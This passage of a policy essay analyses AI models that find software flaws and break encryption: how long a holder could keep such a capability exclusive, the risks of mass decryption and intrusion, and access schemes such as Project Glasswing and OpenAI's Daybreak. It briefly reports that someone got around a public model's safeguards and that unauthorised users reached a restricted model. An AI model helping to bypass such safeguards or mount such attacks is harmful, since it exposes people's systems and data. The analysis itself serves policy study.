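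Even so, access to 70% of websites would not have meant access to 70% of protected data. Many sites that use PHP are blogs or small shops that hold little sensitive data, and the flaws gave no direct way into phones or the many large systems written in other languages.

### Reading recordings compared with breaking in

| | Decrypting recordings | Forging signatures | Breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
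| Needed first | A copy of the traffic | A way to deliver the forgery | A flaw and a path to the machine |
| Traces left with the victim | None | The fake program or certificate | Log entries, new files, odd traffic |
| Main limit on scale | Price per key and access to cables | How many devices trust the key | Risk of discovery |
| Repair | Replace the method, over years | Replace the method, over years | Install an update, often within days |
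| What the holder can alter | Nothing | Whatever the fake program controls | Whatever the machine controls |

Decrypting recordings is by far the hardest of these to notice because it happens on the holder's own computers. Mass intrusion would be hard to keep secret, even with excellent tools, because every break-in adds to the risk of discovery. If each one had a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered, the holder would have about an even chance of being caught at least once in 7,000 break-ins. After a million, it should expect about 100 discoveries. Any one of them could reveal the flaw the holder was using, and an update might then shut the holder out of every other machine with that flaw.

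A broken encryption method takes longer to replace than a software flaw takes to fix. Replacing the method takes years and doesn't protect messages that have already been recorded. A software company can fix a flaw in days, and the fix also protects old files that the intruder has not yet copied.

Software repair is often much slower than that. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, notes that PHP has only a small team of maintainers. Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. In the year to 2 November, the models produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of fixes for only 629, or 12%.

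Some of those flaws are minor, and some reports were only days old. But Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and more than 31,000 candidates had not been reviewed. A company that wanted to spy on people could have used such a list instead of reporting the flaws on it.

### Can defenders use the same systems?

Anything that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run because they can fix bugs before releasing their software. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers became a standard tool for defence, though people once worried that they would help attackers. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so they could start fixing flaws before similar models became common.

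A two-week exercise at the AI Security Institute provides some direct evidence for this view. Staff used several models to search a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including a previously unknown flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate users.

Whether this would stop the holder depends on how quickly defenders find and fix the flaws it relies on. Suppose the holder knows 20 secret flaws in a product, and defenders have a 10% chance each month of fixing any given one. After a year, the holder would still have about six. If the monthly chance were 50%, it would almost certainly have none. Defenders with an equally capable model would find many of the same flaws, but defenders with a much weaker model might keep missing the most important ones.

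The gains will also be uneven. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, says there will almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that are more vulnerable. Hospitals and small companies often run old software that they can't easily update, so their systems can stay vulnerable even after a fix is available.

### Would access be near-universal?

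Decryption alone would give the holder near-universal access only if the holder had recordings of most people's traffic and a break that worked on both ML-KEM and elliptic curves for well under a cent per key. A few governments may have enough taps to supply many of the recordings, but nothing public suggests that anyone has such a break.

The holder would need secret flaws in only a few products to break into most phones and cloud services, because Apple's and Google's systems run nearly all phones and three companies dominate cloud computing. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. But many of those attacks worked only if the victim visited a web page or the attacker already had an account. Nobody has shown that an AI system could use such flaws on hundreds of millions of devices without being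 discovered.

The routes are more dangerous together. The holder could break into a telecoms company to get recordings to decrypt, and may find the keys by breaking into a server. With one broken signing key, it could forge an update and gain access to every device that trusts that key. If the reports about elliptic curves are right, a well-funded holder might already have the money to break a few such keys.

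The evidence so far suggests that a holder of the best current models could probably break into a large share of the organisations it targeted, especially those with old software and nobody monitoring the network, but could not secretly read everyone's data.

The holder could read most conversations without entering every device, because each message can be read on the sender's device and on every recipient's. If the holder had access to 40% of phones, chosen at random, it could read 64% of conversations between two people and more than 99% of group chats with ten members. Someone with a fully updated phone would still be exposed through friends who had put off installing the latest fix.

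## How long could one actor keep the capability to itself?

The argument's third premise is that only the holder has the capability for long enough to use it. Some 20th-century code-breaking secrets stayed exclusive for years, one of them for about 16. A single discovery made with AI is more likely to stay exclusive for months, because several organisations have systems that might make it too. But a holder whose AI stayed ahead of everyone else's could keep making new discoveries as others caught up with its old ones.

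### Nobody but us

Governments, criminals and ordinary people now use the same phones, operating systems and encryption. An agency that leaves a weakness unfixed to spy on foreigners therefore leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. *Nobody But Us*, by the security scholar Ben Buchanan, describes how American intelligence tried to avoid this problem by fixing the weaknesses that others could exploit and keeping the ones that only the United States could. An agency that keeps such a weakness is betting that no rival will discover it, or that none will have the means to use it.

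Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, thought the agency had no duty to get a weakness fixed if exploiting it took "four acres of Cray" supercomputers. The shared Diffie–Hellman primes may have been such a weakness. Buchanan cites an estimate that a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack one prime a year, and that cracking a single prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted tunnels that many companies use for remote staff. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it built such a machine.

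Cost also becomes less of a barrier as computing gets cheaper, and major states are no longer the only actors that could attack a 1,024-bit key.

Buchanan thought the approach was coming to an end, for three reasons. Rivals had become more skilled, strong encryption had become the default, and police forces wanted the same tools, which brought the tools into court and public view. His best example of a skilled rival involves Juniper, which makes network equipment for customers including NATO and the US government. In 2008 someone, probably the NSA, altered Juniper's code so that its encryption relied on a random-number generator with a hidden back door. In 2012 another actor, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, took over that back door by replacing the secret constants with its own.

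Theft ended another of these monopolies. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool for spreading through networks of Windows computers, for five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but hackers used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of computers without the patch, disrupting hospitals across Britain.

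A nobody-but-us weakness can also lose its value without a rival learning to exploit it. According to the NSA's internal documents, a target who learns what the agency can break will avoid it, even without knowing how the method works.

### Secrets in mathematics

James Ellis, at the British agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson worked out the equivalent of the Diffie–Hellman exchange the following year. Academics in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, apparently without knowing of GCHQ's work. GCHQ did not disclose that work until 1997, but it gained little from its head start because it considered the methods impractical at the time.

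Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer and was much more useful to an attacker. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted versions. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to learn about the key. IBM's designers knew of the technique by 1974, while they were working on DES, and strengthened the cipher against it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that they had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, because it worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if they had published it.

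One actor could keep the capability to itself for more or less time than these examples suggest. Historians can date only the secrets that came out, and any that agencies still keep may have lasted the longest. But very few people outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s, while thousands do now, with AI to help them.

The weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI found may be another long-kept secret. Wang claims, on thin evidence, that the NSA has known of it since 2015. If so, public researchers missed it for at least 11 years, and then the two AI companies found it within a short time of each other.

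### Secrets in software

There is much more data on software flaws. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the American research institute RAND, covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private group that RAND considered a reasonable stand-in for a government agency. On average, an exploit remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years. A quarter became known within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding.

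*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher figures in a study of more than 2,600 serious flaws reported to the makers of open-source software. It counted how often a second party reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system, but only two flaws out of 57 for OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. An earlier version, which still included duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing and repeat reports from the same person, put the overall rate at 15 to 20%.

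The two teams studied different kinds of flaw. RAND's group chose flaws it could use in an attack, which are probably harder to find than the average reported flaw. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for bug-hunters, support this. A second person reported 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% of those one level down.

The two studies also counted different events. RAND took a flaw off its list when the flaw became public, so its data would miss a foreign agency that found the flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about that kind of discovery. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the fix came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already fixed. More than 60% of the repeat reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first.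 Some of the people who sent them may have been following the same tip, in which case their discoveries were not fully independent.

The gap between RAND's estimate and Herr and colleagues' is smaller than the headline figures suggest. RAND's 5.7% describes a stock of exploits that the researchers kept updating, removing those that had become public and adding new ones. The stock therefore came to consist largely of exploits that had stayed secret for a long time and recent additions that had had little time to become public. If a quarter of exploits became public within 18 months, then at a steady rate about 17% did so in their first year, which is within Herr and colleagues' range.

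The disagreement hardly matters to an actor that knows of many flaws. If it had 20, it would expect to have about 19 that no one else had found after a year at RAND's 6% rediscovery rate, and about 16 at the 22% Android rate. But the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to leave one dangerous flaw unfixed.

Both studies predate AI that can find flaws by itself. Herr and colleagues counted two parties finding the same flaw with the same tool as a genuine rediscovery, and noted that a widely available tool makes rediscovery more likely. When thousands of people point the same language model at the same program, many of them will find the same flaws, so rediscovery rates are probably higher today.

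### A simple model

Suppose the holder has k rivals, and each would rediscover the break at an average rate of r times a year. If they work independently and their rates stay constant, their combined rate is kr a year, so the holder's monopoly lasts 1/(kr) years on average. With four rivals at a rate of 0.5 each, that is six months. The chance that the monopoly lasts at least t years is e^(−krt).

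| Rivals | Rate for each, per year | Expected exclusivity | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 90% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.5 years | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 months | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 weeks | 0.7% |

Individual monopolies could be much shorter or longer than the average. With four rivals, each at a rate of 0.5 per year, half of all monopolies would end within about four months, but one in seven would last more than a year.

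The rivals aren't really independent. They train similar models on the same published research, so a problem that is hard for one is probably hard for all of them. Suppose all four have the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average rate is still 0.5, but the expected monopoly grows from six months to about 17, and the chance that it lasts a year rises from 14% to 35%. The holder could, by luck, have found something that nobody else's methods are suited to finding. If the rivals also share their methods, the monopoly gets shorter, because progress by one raises everybody's rate.

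Rivals' rates also rise as models improve. If each rival's rate started at 0.5 and doubled every six months, the monopoly would have about a 1% chance of lasting a year, compared with 14% if the rates stayed constant.

The last omission is that an announcement gives rivals a hint. Claude at first gave up on AES because it expected to find nothing easy. A rival who knows that a weakness exists has a good reason to keep its models searching. If the news doubled each rival's rate of discovery, a six-month monopoly would shrink to three months.

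Warning people without giving such a hint is difficult, since they need to know what to replace. The US agencies did not name the weak method in December, but Wang tried to identify it from the methods that the NSA still allowed and from Google's decision to drop certificates using one particular 256-bit curve. On 5 December Cook observed that the rumours had become more specific in the previous couple of weeks. If the rumours are accurate, a rival now knows which family of methods to attack and roughly how large an improvement to look for.

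### Two laboratories within months

| Secret | First known holder | Next to get it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |
| Juniper back door | Probably the NSA, 2008 | An unknown actor, 2012 | 4 years |
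| EternalBlue | NSA | Shadow Brokers | About 5 years |
| The unpublished weakness | Anthropic, by October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Perhaps a month or two |

The last row relies on the New York Times report that Tangermann summarises. It is a single case, so it is weak evidence about the average gap, even though it looks like a sharp break with the past. Under the simple model, a one-month gap is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average anywhere from eight days to more than three years. The start date is also uncertain, and OpenAI may have had a hint, since the two companies are a short drive apart in San Francisco and hire from the same small group of researchers.

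The case is still stronger evidence of what will happen next than the older ones, because the next rediscovery will probably also involve AI. It suggests that a monopoly is unlikely to last many years unless rivals stop looking.

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's almost stopped in November. Suppose an actor with the capability has four rivals searching for it. If two stopped, the actor's expected monopoly would double from six months to a year, and the two still searching would be those the NSA can't ask to stop.

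### Leaks

A rival could steal the discovery instead of making it. The mathematical idea may be the easiest part to steal, because it might fit on a few pages and a researcher could memorize it. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But more people now know something about the weakness, because the companies briefed the US government and the NSA briefed Britain.

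The model can also include leaks by insiders. If 200 people know the secret and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, leaks add 0.2 to the yearly rate. With four rivals, each with a yearly rate of 0.5, leaks shorten the expected monopoly only from six months to about five and a half. If no rival could rediscover the break, the monopoly would last about five years on average before an insider leaked it. Leaks therefore matter most for the discoveries that are hardest to repeat.

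Large groups have sometimes kept codebreaking secrets well. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park at its peak, and the public learned little about their success against Enigma until 1974. Yet one of them, John Cairncross, passed decrypts to the Soviet Union during the war. An actor with a codebreaking AI could likewise believe that only it had the secret when a rival already had it.

The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be worth more to a thief than any one discovery because the thief could use them to look for others. Two trillion weights of one byte each take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive and take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. To run the model at scale, the thief would still need many expensive chips, which a state could get more easily than a criminal gang could.

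Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is slower but doesn't require a break-in. It can pass on general skill in mathematics and programming, though not a discovery that the stronger model refuses to discuss. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A rival could still copy the general skill and use it to develop its own attacks.

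Rivals who don't steal the capability have to wait until their own models are good enough to find the weakness. The best downloadable models are Chinese. They are some months behind the leading American models and further behind the unreleased ones that found the weakness. Wang expects a Chinese model to make the same discovery within months to a year, which is a guess but fits the current lag. The estimate could be too long if a Chinese agency has better models than Chinese companies publish, or too short if the discovery depended on an unusual idea.

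Once a downloadable model is good enough, more than a handful of groups could compete to find the break. If 1,000 groups were searching and each had a 1% chance of success in a year, one of them would find it in about five weeks on average. If Cook's estimate is right, using the break might still cost $10 million or more a key, so it could be that only states and very rich criminals could afford to use it, even after everybody knew the method.

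### Why a few months could be enough

If a government were the only one with the capability for six months, it could spend that time decrypting traffic it had recorded over the previous ten years. It would keep what it had decrypted even after a rival gained the capability. How much it could read in those six months would depend mainly on the cost of breaking each key.

Even after a rival makes the same discovery, the holder can keep reading encrypted data until people replace the broken encryption method, which can take years. The holder loses only its advantage over that rival. The rival has the same reasons to keep the discovery secret, so both may go on reading everyone else's data.

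Even the advantage over that rival may not disappear. A Chinese laboratory that rediscovered an American method, for example, could not use it on traffic that China had never recorded. Buchanan lists American advantages that don't depend on secret mathematics, including access to major cables and legal power over the companies that store much of the world's data. By a leaked NSA estimate, about 90% of internet traffic at one time crossed the United States.

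The holder could also use the first few months to extend its lead. It could use passwords from decrypted traffic to enter other systems and install programs that would keep working after the owners replaced the broken encryption. It could read rival researchers' messages to see how close they were to the same capability, and it could copy their models' weights. If a rival was about to succeed, the holder could publish the weakness first, so that the rival would have less time to use it.

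A steady supply of discoveries would matter more than how long any one of them stayed secret. Suppose the holder makes a new discovery every four months on average and keeps each one to itself for six months. It would have at least one exclusive discovery about 78% of the time. The holder's AI would have to stay ahead, because a rival that caught up would find new weaknesses just as early. Four months is a very cautious assumption for software flaws, given how many the best models already find. It is probably much too short for weaknesses in widely used encryption, since the public knows of only one that AI has found.

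## Who should be allowed to use such a capability?

Until others catch up, whoever controls a codebreaking or hacking AI decides who else may use it. The developer could keep it for itself, hand it to one state's intelligence agency, share it with vetted defenders, put it under the joint control of several states, release it to everyone, or let nobody use it. Four tests help compare these arrangements: how easily the holder could abuse the capability, how likely it is to leak to attackers, how quickly weaknesses would be repaired, and whether the people affected have good reason to accept the arrangement.

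Who should have access depends on what the AI can do, because wide access does much more good when the AI finds software bugs than when it breaks the mathematics behind encryption. A company that makes hospital software needs a bug-finding AI to search its own code, since few outsiders will ever look at it. The company doesn't need an AI that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. It only needs to know that the cryptography is unsafe and what to replace it with.

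### Six arrangements

The best argument for leaving the capability with its developer is that very few people would have it. A company also has no troops or prosecutors, and usually no taps on internet cables, so it can do less with other people's secrets than a state can. But it can't repair most of the products in which its AI finds flaws, and nobody outside the company has agreed to let it have this power.

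The developer also keeps the capability under most of the other arrangements, because it can switch off the safeguards it puts on everyone else's version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's restricted model and its public one, Claude Fable 5.2, share an underlying model.

An intelligence agency has long experience guarding secrets, answers to a government and can privately warn the operators of sensitive systems. However, it may also have an archive of intercepted traffic, which gives it a strong reason to exploit a weakness instead of reporting it. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for five years without reporting the weakness it exploited. The NSA's proposal to see AI companies' findings first would be a step towards giving an intelligence agency control of the capability.

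Vetted defenders can use such a system to find and fix flaws in their own products, but each new user could also let an attacker in. If each user has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so per year, the chance that it happens in a given year is about 1% with ten users at one company. With 10,000 users at 200 organisations, it would happen about ten times a year. However, a stolen login does much less harm than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can cancel the login.

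A group of states could require every member to approve each use, so that no government could turn the capability on its own critics. Crypto AG is a discouraging precedent, since West German unease did not stop the CIA from selling rigged machines to NATO allies.

Open release would remove the advantage that makes a single holder dangerous, and nobody would have to decide who deserves protection. If the AI finds software bugs, well-staffed companies might even benefit more than attackers. But if a way to break a common encryption method with little computing power became public, anyone with recordings of messages encrypted that way could read them, and no update would make those messages private again. The developer also couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded.

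Finally, the developer could withhold the skill from everyone or try to train it out, which would prevent abuse until a rival acquired it. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this by adding safeguards to the models their own staff use as well as the ones they sell. Training the skill out completely would be harder. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview as a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software, so removing the hacking ability would probably make the model worse at working with software in general. Defenders would also lose a way of finding weaknesses before attackers do.

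| Who may use it | Abuse by the holder | Leakage to attackers | Speed of repair | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Few people, but no outsider to object | Low | Slow; most of the affected products belong to others | Weak |
| One state's agency | High; it has recordings and reasons to spy | Low | Slow if it prefers to exploit the weakness | Some at home, little abroad |
| Vetted defenders | Moderate; many users, each with limited access | Moderate | Fast for their own software | Depends on who does the vetting |
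| A group of states | Lower for members than for outsiders | Moderate | Depends on agreement | Good among members only |
| Everyone | No single holder, many small abusers | Complete | Fast for the well-staffed, too slow for others | Nobody is excluded, but few people would consent to the exposure |
| Nobody | Lowest, if outsiders can verify it | Low until a rival catches up | Slow | Good, if outsiders can verify it |

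No arrangement passes all four tests. For software flaws, vetted defenders have the best claim to access, because repair is urgent and the developer can revoke it. For a practical break of a widely used encryption method, it would be better if nobody used the break on real data. A small group would check the finding, and everyone else would learn what to replace.

### A head start for defenders

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed what it called differential access. Developers would release low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones and deny the most dangerous to almost everyone. Defenders would get priority at every level so that they could fix their systems before attackers got similar tools.

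The value of a head start depends on how many flaws are repaired during it. A company that fixes 30% of its remaining flaws each month would have about 6% of the original flaws left after eight months. One that fixes 5% a month would still have two-thirds of them, and a detailed list of those flaws that someone could steal.

The head start may also be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

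### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put this idea into practice on 7 April, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. The 11 named partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four makers of devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

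Partners were to use the model for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and priced the model at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written (a token is a word or part of one). It also promised $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic did not announce how many they had fixed, and it called checking, reporting and patching the flaws the new bottleneck. Its November figures for open-source software showed known fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported, which suggests that the bottleneck remained. In one quick success, Mozilla patched 271 flaws in Firefox after a single pass by the model, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

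The loudest complaints came from Europe. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May. Two days later the European Parliament held a session on the model, but Anthropic did not attend, citing the short notice. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called this "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

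The White House, as well as Anthropic, kept Europeans out. In April Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that the company intended to give European banks access, but the White House blocked a plan to add about 70 organisations. Officials worried about misuse and thought the controls and monitoring for a larger group did not yet exist. They had some reason to worry, since unauthorised users had got into Mythos soon after its launch. Yet the NSA was itself using the model. The Next Web also notes that not every European authority wanted immediate access. Switzerland's financial regulator feared that banks' security teams could not cope with everything the model would find.

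On 2 June Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Ten days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company switched both models off for every customer to comply.

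According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the danger, but Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

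About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Engadget reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had begun offering Mythos 5 abroad by mid-July. Only a few banks in Britain had access then, mainly local branches of American banks, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

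Security teams can now apply for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme. It costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, though it plans to offer checks that run on customers' own systems instead. The stored data can include a customer's code and the flaws the model has found in it, which gives Anthropic more information that it could itself misuse.

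### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began with identity checks instead of a list of partners. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains that a request to find the flaws in "my code" could come from the code's owner or from a thief. The request reads the same either way, so the company needs to know something about the person making it.

In April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred objective criteria that software could eventually apply.

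The programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. They need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations and adds models trained specifically for hacking. Users at both levels may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

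The Red level allows far more than the Blue level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of them at the Blue level, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% at the Red level. Someone with only Blue access can find and patch flaws but may be unable to prove to a doubtful software maker that a flaw is dangerous.

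OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. In the company's tests, it turned 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that OpenAI gave the model the top rating on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of customers could use it at first. Even Red customers need separate approval from OpenAI.

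OpenAI has published more about software repairs than Anthropic has about its partners' repairs. By April, OpenAI's code-scanning tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 new serious flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

OpenAI's programme seems to have caused less anger abroad, partly because the company offered European banks GPT-5.5 while Mythos was closed to them (Payment Expert, 2026). Security researchers complained more about the models' refusals than about being shut out. But the US government also influenced OpenAI's choices, asking it in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

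Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have become more alike. Anthropic now takes applications, and OpenAI's criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which an identity check can't establish. OpenAI's early preference for objective criteria has been hard to maintain for its most dangerous models.

### Choosing whose systems are safe

Critics of differential access object that it lets companies choose whose systems are safe. If attackers give up on well-defended companies and turn to those without the tools, the excluded organisations could even be worse off than if nobody had received help.

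The best reply is that when Mozilla or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including a bank in Frankfurt that has never used Mythos. Anthropic says it chose the organisations it added in June with this in mind, and estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This justifies giving access first to the makers of widely used software.

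Giving access only to selected partners does little to protect software that a bank or ministry wrote for itself, because nobody else is looking for its flaws. In June, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. It had about 200 partners at the time, at most about 0.1% of that number.

Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would make the choice of who gets access easier to accept. Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" when the government cut off its customers, and an organisation that Anthropic turns away could reasonably ask for the same.

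### Sharing the finding but not the capability

Outsiders can judge the danger of a mathematical weakness without having the AI that found it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which academic and industry cryptographers set up in November, advises on how to disclose such discoveries and whom to warn. Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the group. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis described it as independent.

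CIRG lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM. Most work in the United States, several in Europe and one in Singapore. None lists a Chinese institution. Lyubashevsky helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which helps him assess an attack on them but also gives him a reason to hope that it fails.

The group's first case was the lattice attack. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts of its papers to several members of the group and to the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. With help from AI models, the group improved the attack and estimated its cost. It released its assessment on the day the papers came out, so other researchers could check both.

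The group has published no rules for choosing cases or releasing findings, and it is unclear whether it has any formal authority. A company can choose what to show the group and can ignore its advice.

The lattice attack was also an easy test, because nobody could have used it. Independent review would be more useful for the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret, because the public can't check it. In their joint statement, the companies describe consulting closely with the US government about what to disclose and when, but they don't mention outside reviewers.

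Reviewers could confirm that such a weakness exists without learning how it works. They would generate a new elliptic-curve key, give the company only the public half and see whether it could work out the private half. If the rumours are right, a 180-bit key would take about 2⁶⁰ steps to break, which a large company has the computing power to do. The best published method needs about 2⁹⁰ steps, a billion times as many, so a correct answer would be convincing evidence of the weakness.

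Komaitis wants many more people involved and points to how internet engineers responded to the Snowden leaks. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, began discussing mass surveillance in July 2013. By May 2014, after more than a thousand emails in the final review alone, it had agreed to treat such surveillance as an attack that new standards should resist. This is a good model for designing repairs but a poor one for deciding what to do about a secret weakness, because everyone on the mailing list would learn about it.

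### Countries outside the circle

Britain is the only foreign country that the NSA is publicly known to have briefed on the secret weakness. Its cyber agency learned enough to tell the Financial Times that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, as Constantin reports. Other governments have to rely on public advice and on clues such as AI companies' plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum methods, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

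A country can follow the advice to switch without knowing which method is weak, but it has to trust the advice. The United States has an interest in other countries using encryption it can read, and the NSA probably put the back door in Juniper's equipment. A suspicious government could protect itself by combining ML-KEM with a method based on different mathematics, which CIRG recommends for ordinary technical reasons.

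Exclusion from the tools may have more lasting effects. In July Harriet Rees, the British government's adviser on AI in banking, called the banks' lack of access to Mythos a reason for Britain to build its own AI models, and suggested closer ties with AI companies in France and China. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, promised a plan for "AI sovereignty" the same day. An order from Washington had just cut off all customers from Mythos 5 for more than two weeks, so foreign banks had good reason not to depend on it.

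The dispute was one cause, but Payment Expert notes that Europe was already trying to rely less on American payment companies. Building a competitive model also takes years and a lot of money, so excluded countries are more likely to start by buying from another supplier or downloading a Chinese model.

If some new programmes did eventually succeed, the original holder would lose its advantage sooner. In the simple model of rediscovery, going from four capable rivals to six cuts the expected monopoly from six months to four. Each of the two new programmes could also gain the ability to spy on everyone else.

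Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has asked the United States to coordinate with other countries because financial systems cross borders. Sharing warnings and fixes would meet much of that need without giving anyone else the capability, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the capability for spying.

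## What could stop the holder from abusing it?

The NSA protects the US government's most sensitive systems, and it also reads other countries' messages. If it learns of a weakness in a common encryption method, it must choose between getting the method replaced to protect those systems and keeping quiet so it can use the weakness to read messages. Britain's GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre advises the public, has the same conflict of interest. An agency with a codebreaking AI would face this choice every time the AI found such a weakness.

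Laws, technical locks, outside inspectors and the holder's own staff could all restrain the holder to some extent, but most of these checks stop working if nobody outside knows the capability exists.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and Bullrun

The best-known case of an agency putting spying ahead of protection is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST approved in 2006 after the NSA had promoted it. Programs make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, recounts how Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained in August 2007 that a secret relationship between Dual_EC_DRBG's constants could make its output predictable.

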